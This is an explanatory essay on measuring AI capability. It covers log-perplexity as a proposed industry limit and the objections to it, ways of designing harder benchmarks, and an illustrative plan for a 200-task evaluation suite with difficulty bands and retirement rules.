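Cost can distinguish models of equal quality. If two models score 97% and one costs a tenth as much, the difference matters to a buyer, though it isn't evidence that the cheaper model can do harder work. Cost trends also depend on the unit used. Zhu's quality-adjusted price per token fell steeply, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens.

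### Measure how well a model predicts text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives each correct token a 50% chance has a log-perplexity of 0.69, and a better predictor has a lower one. Every token contributes to the score and there is no pass mark, so even slight improvements can register.

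On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well their models predict it. Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

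OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on unseen text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Such a change could easily have gone unnoticed on saturated benchmarks. The acceleration might also be partly an artefact, a concern that Don't Worry About the Vase attributes to Toby Ord but doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the set of unseen text is small.

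Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training or the format of the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The first objection has the clearest evidence:

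| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. The three models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Someone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress of the first reasoning models.

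Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each company's models split text into tokens differently. If two models have a total loss of 20 on the same passage, one that splits it into 25 tokens averages 0.8 per token and one that splits it into 40 averages 0.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference, but both companies would also have to use the same passage. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could supply shared texts fairly easily. They worry more that companies would deliberately game the measure. For example, a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support limiting perplexity as part of a wider set of limits.

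The less accurate of two models can even have the better perplexity, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose one model gives the right answer a 51% chance on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.67. A second model gives the right answer a 99% chance on nine questions and a 10% chance on the last. It gets only nine right but has a better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.24.

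Perplexity therefore suits developers comparing successive base models on the same text, but it is a poor substitute for tasks when measuring what a finished model can do. It also has a lower limit, because some text is unpredictable to any reader, and nobody knows how close models are to that limit.

### Which features can a harder test give up?

In arguing for harder tests, Epoch AI identifies four features of the tasks in benchmarks like GPQA: they use only text, they are easy to grade, they take experts no more than several hours, and experts do them better than AI does. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered that combination obsolete and advised designers to give up at least one of the features.

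Adding images is probably the easiest change. Epoch AI's staff photographed the labelled parts of an IKEA kit and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part is first used. The best models scored about 40%, though the task seems to take people well under half an hour. One enthusiast could build a test like this in a week.

Longer tasks could include large software projects or a series of card games in which the model has to learn from earlier rounds. But long tasks aren't always hard. On GraphWalks, which tests how well models keep track of very long inputs, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

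If designers accept harder grading, they can use judges from fields where people already assess each other's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI proofs by the same rules as students' proofs. Epoch AI suggests trying law reviews, scientific conferences and short-story contests next. If designers don't require human experts to outperform the models, they can use unsolved problems or tasks with open-ended scores.

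### Is it a losing race?

All of this takes more time and money than writing exam questions. On the podcast, the host Anson Ho gave the pessimists' argument that a benchmark can now cost millions of dollars and take six months to build, and that models may master it within a year or two, or even before it is finished. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months, so designers have to aim for tasks about three times as long as the ones models can barely do when the work begins. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR's approach would need 4,800 hours for 30 week-long tasks, which would cost $480,000 at $100 an hour.

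Adamczewski answers that the benefits rise along with the costs, because knowing what AI can do matters more as AI becomes more powerful, and the only team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something very valuable. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggests judging the cost as a share of AI companies' revenue. He also recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. Burnham considers a benchmark useful even if it is saturated on release, because it corrects people's impression of what models can do.

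AI can help build the tasks, and Adamczewski guesses that it doubles the speed. Several people can write tasks at the same time, but somebody still has to think of them. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Burnham says the bottleneck is finding interesting unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, and AI is not yet very good at that.

Burnham argues that if a task someone wants done still defeats a model after half a day of trying, someone can build a benchmark around it. That is a good reason to think hard tasks will not run out soon, but it doesn't show that anyone can collect 200 of them, grade them reliably and finish before models catch up. The optimists are probably right that money won't be the obstacle, since a few million dollars is small compared with what AI companies spend. The pessimists have a stronger case about time, because more money speeds up only the work that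 people can do in parallel. A benchmark that is already saturated on release can correct a mistaken impression once, but it can't track later progress.

### An illustrative suite of 200 tasks

The remedies leave different gaps, so an evaluator will usually need more than one.

| Remedy | Near zero | Near 100% | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty bands | Separates models that pass some hard tasks | Keeps easy passes from hiding harder failures | Enough tasks in every band |
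| Tasks chosen for each model | Needs easy enough tasks | Needs hard enough tasks | Results from many earlier models |
| Joined benchmarks | Needs an easier benchmark | Needs a harder benchmark | Models tested on both |
| Open-ended scores | No help to an agent that makes no progress | Room until a hidden limit | Identical hardware and careful checking |
| Perplexity | Registers small gains | Room until an unknown limit | Access to the base model |
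| Harder tasks | Makes a floor effect more likely | Restores headroom | Experts' time |

The example plan below combines difficulty bands, joined versions and a steady supply of harder tasks. Its numbers would change with the subject and the budget. The bands are based on the best current model's expected success rate. The last column gives the size of the change if a new model doubles the odds of success, assuming that every task in a band has the success rate shown.

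| Band | Tasks | Share | Attempts per task | Assumed success rate | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 30 | 15% | 10 | 97% | 1.2 |
| 20% to 80% | 70 | 35% | 4 | 50% | 4.1 |
| 2% to 20% | 50 | 25% | 8 | 8% | 3.0 |
| Below 2% | 50 | 25% | 10 | 0.5% | 0.9 |

The two middle bands provide most of the information about a model's progress. The easiest band is for detecting unreliability, so the evaluator should report how often a model passes all ten attempts at a task. The hardest band is for detecting first successes and later supplying tasks for the middle bands. If the model's average success rate there is 0.5%, its 500 attempts have a better than 90% chance of producing at least one pass, whether it is equally likely to pass every task or can pass only one, a quarter of the time. After the odds of success have doubled three times, the assumed success rates in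 the two hardest bands will be about 4% and 41%, so both bands will be more informative than at the start.

If an attempt costs $1, $5, $20 and $50 in the four bands, from easiest to hardest, testing one model costs $34,700, and 72% of that goes on the hardest band. Running only two attempts per task in that band would reduce the total to $14,700, but it would also reduce the chance of seeing at least one pass to 39% for a model with a 0.5% success rate on those tasks.

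A new task should join the set only after a reference solution has passed it and an agent that does nothing has failed it. The evaluator then uses trial attempts by models from several developers to determine the task's difficulty band, and leaves those attempts out of the scores.

A task is ready to retire once the best models from three developers have passed it on all ten attempts in two successive rounds of testing. The evaluator should keep a random sample of mastered tasks in the easiest band, since keeping only those that models still sometimes fail would make the models look less reliable than they are. The evaluator must remove a faulty task from every model's results, including old ones. A task that nobody has solved stays in, but an expert should check each year that it still works.

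The evaluator should replace no more than 40 tasks at a time and run at least five models on both the old and new versions, including some that do moderately well on each, so that the two versions can share a scale. The evaluator should start work on the next 50 hard tasks when the best model passes 5% of attempts in the hardest band. If writing them takes six months and the odds of success double every 3.6 months, the best model's success rate in that band will be about 14% when the new tasks are ready, which still leaves plenty of room to measure progress.
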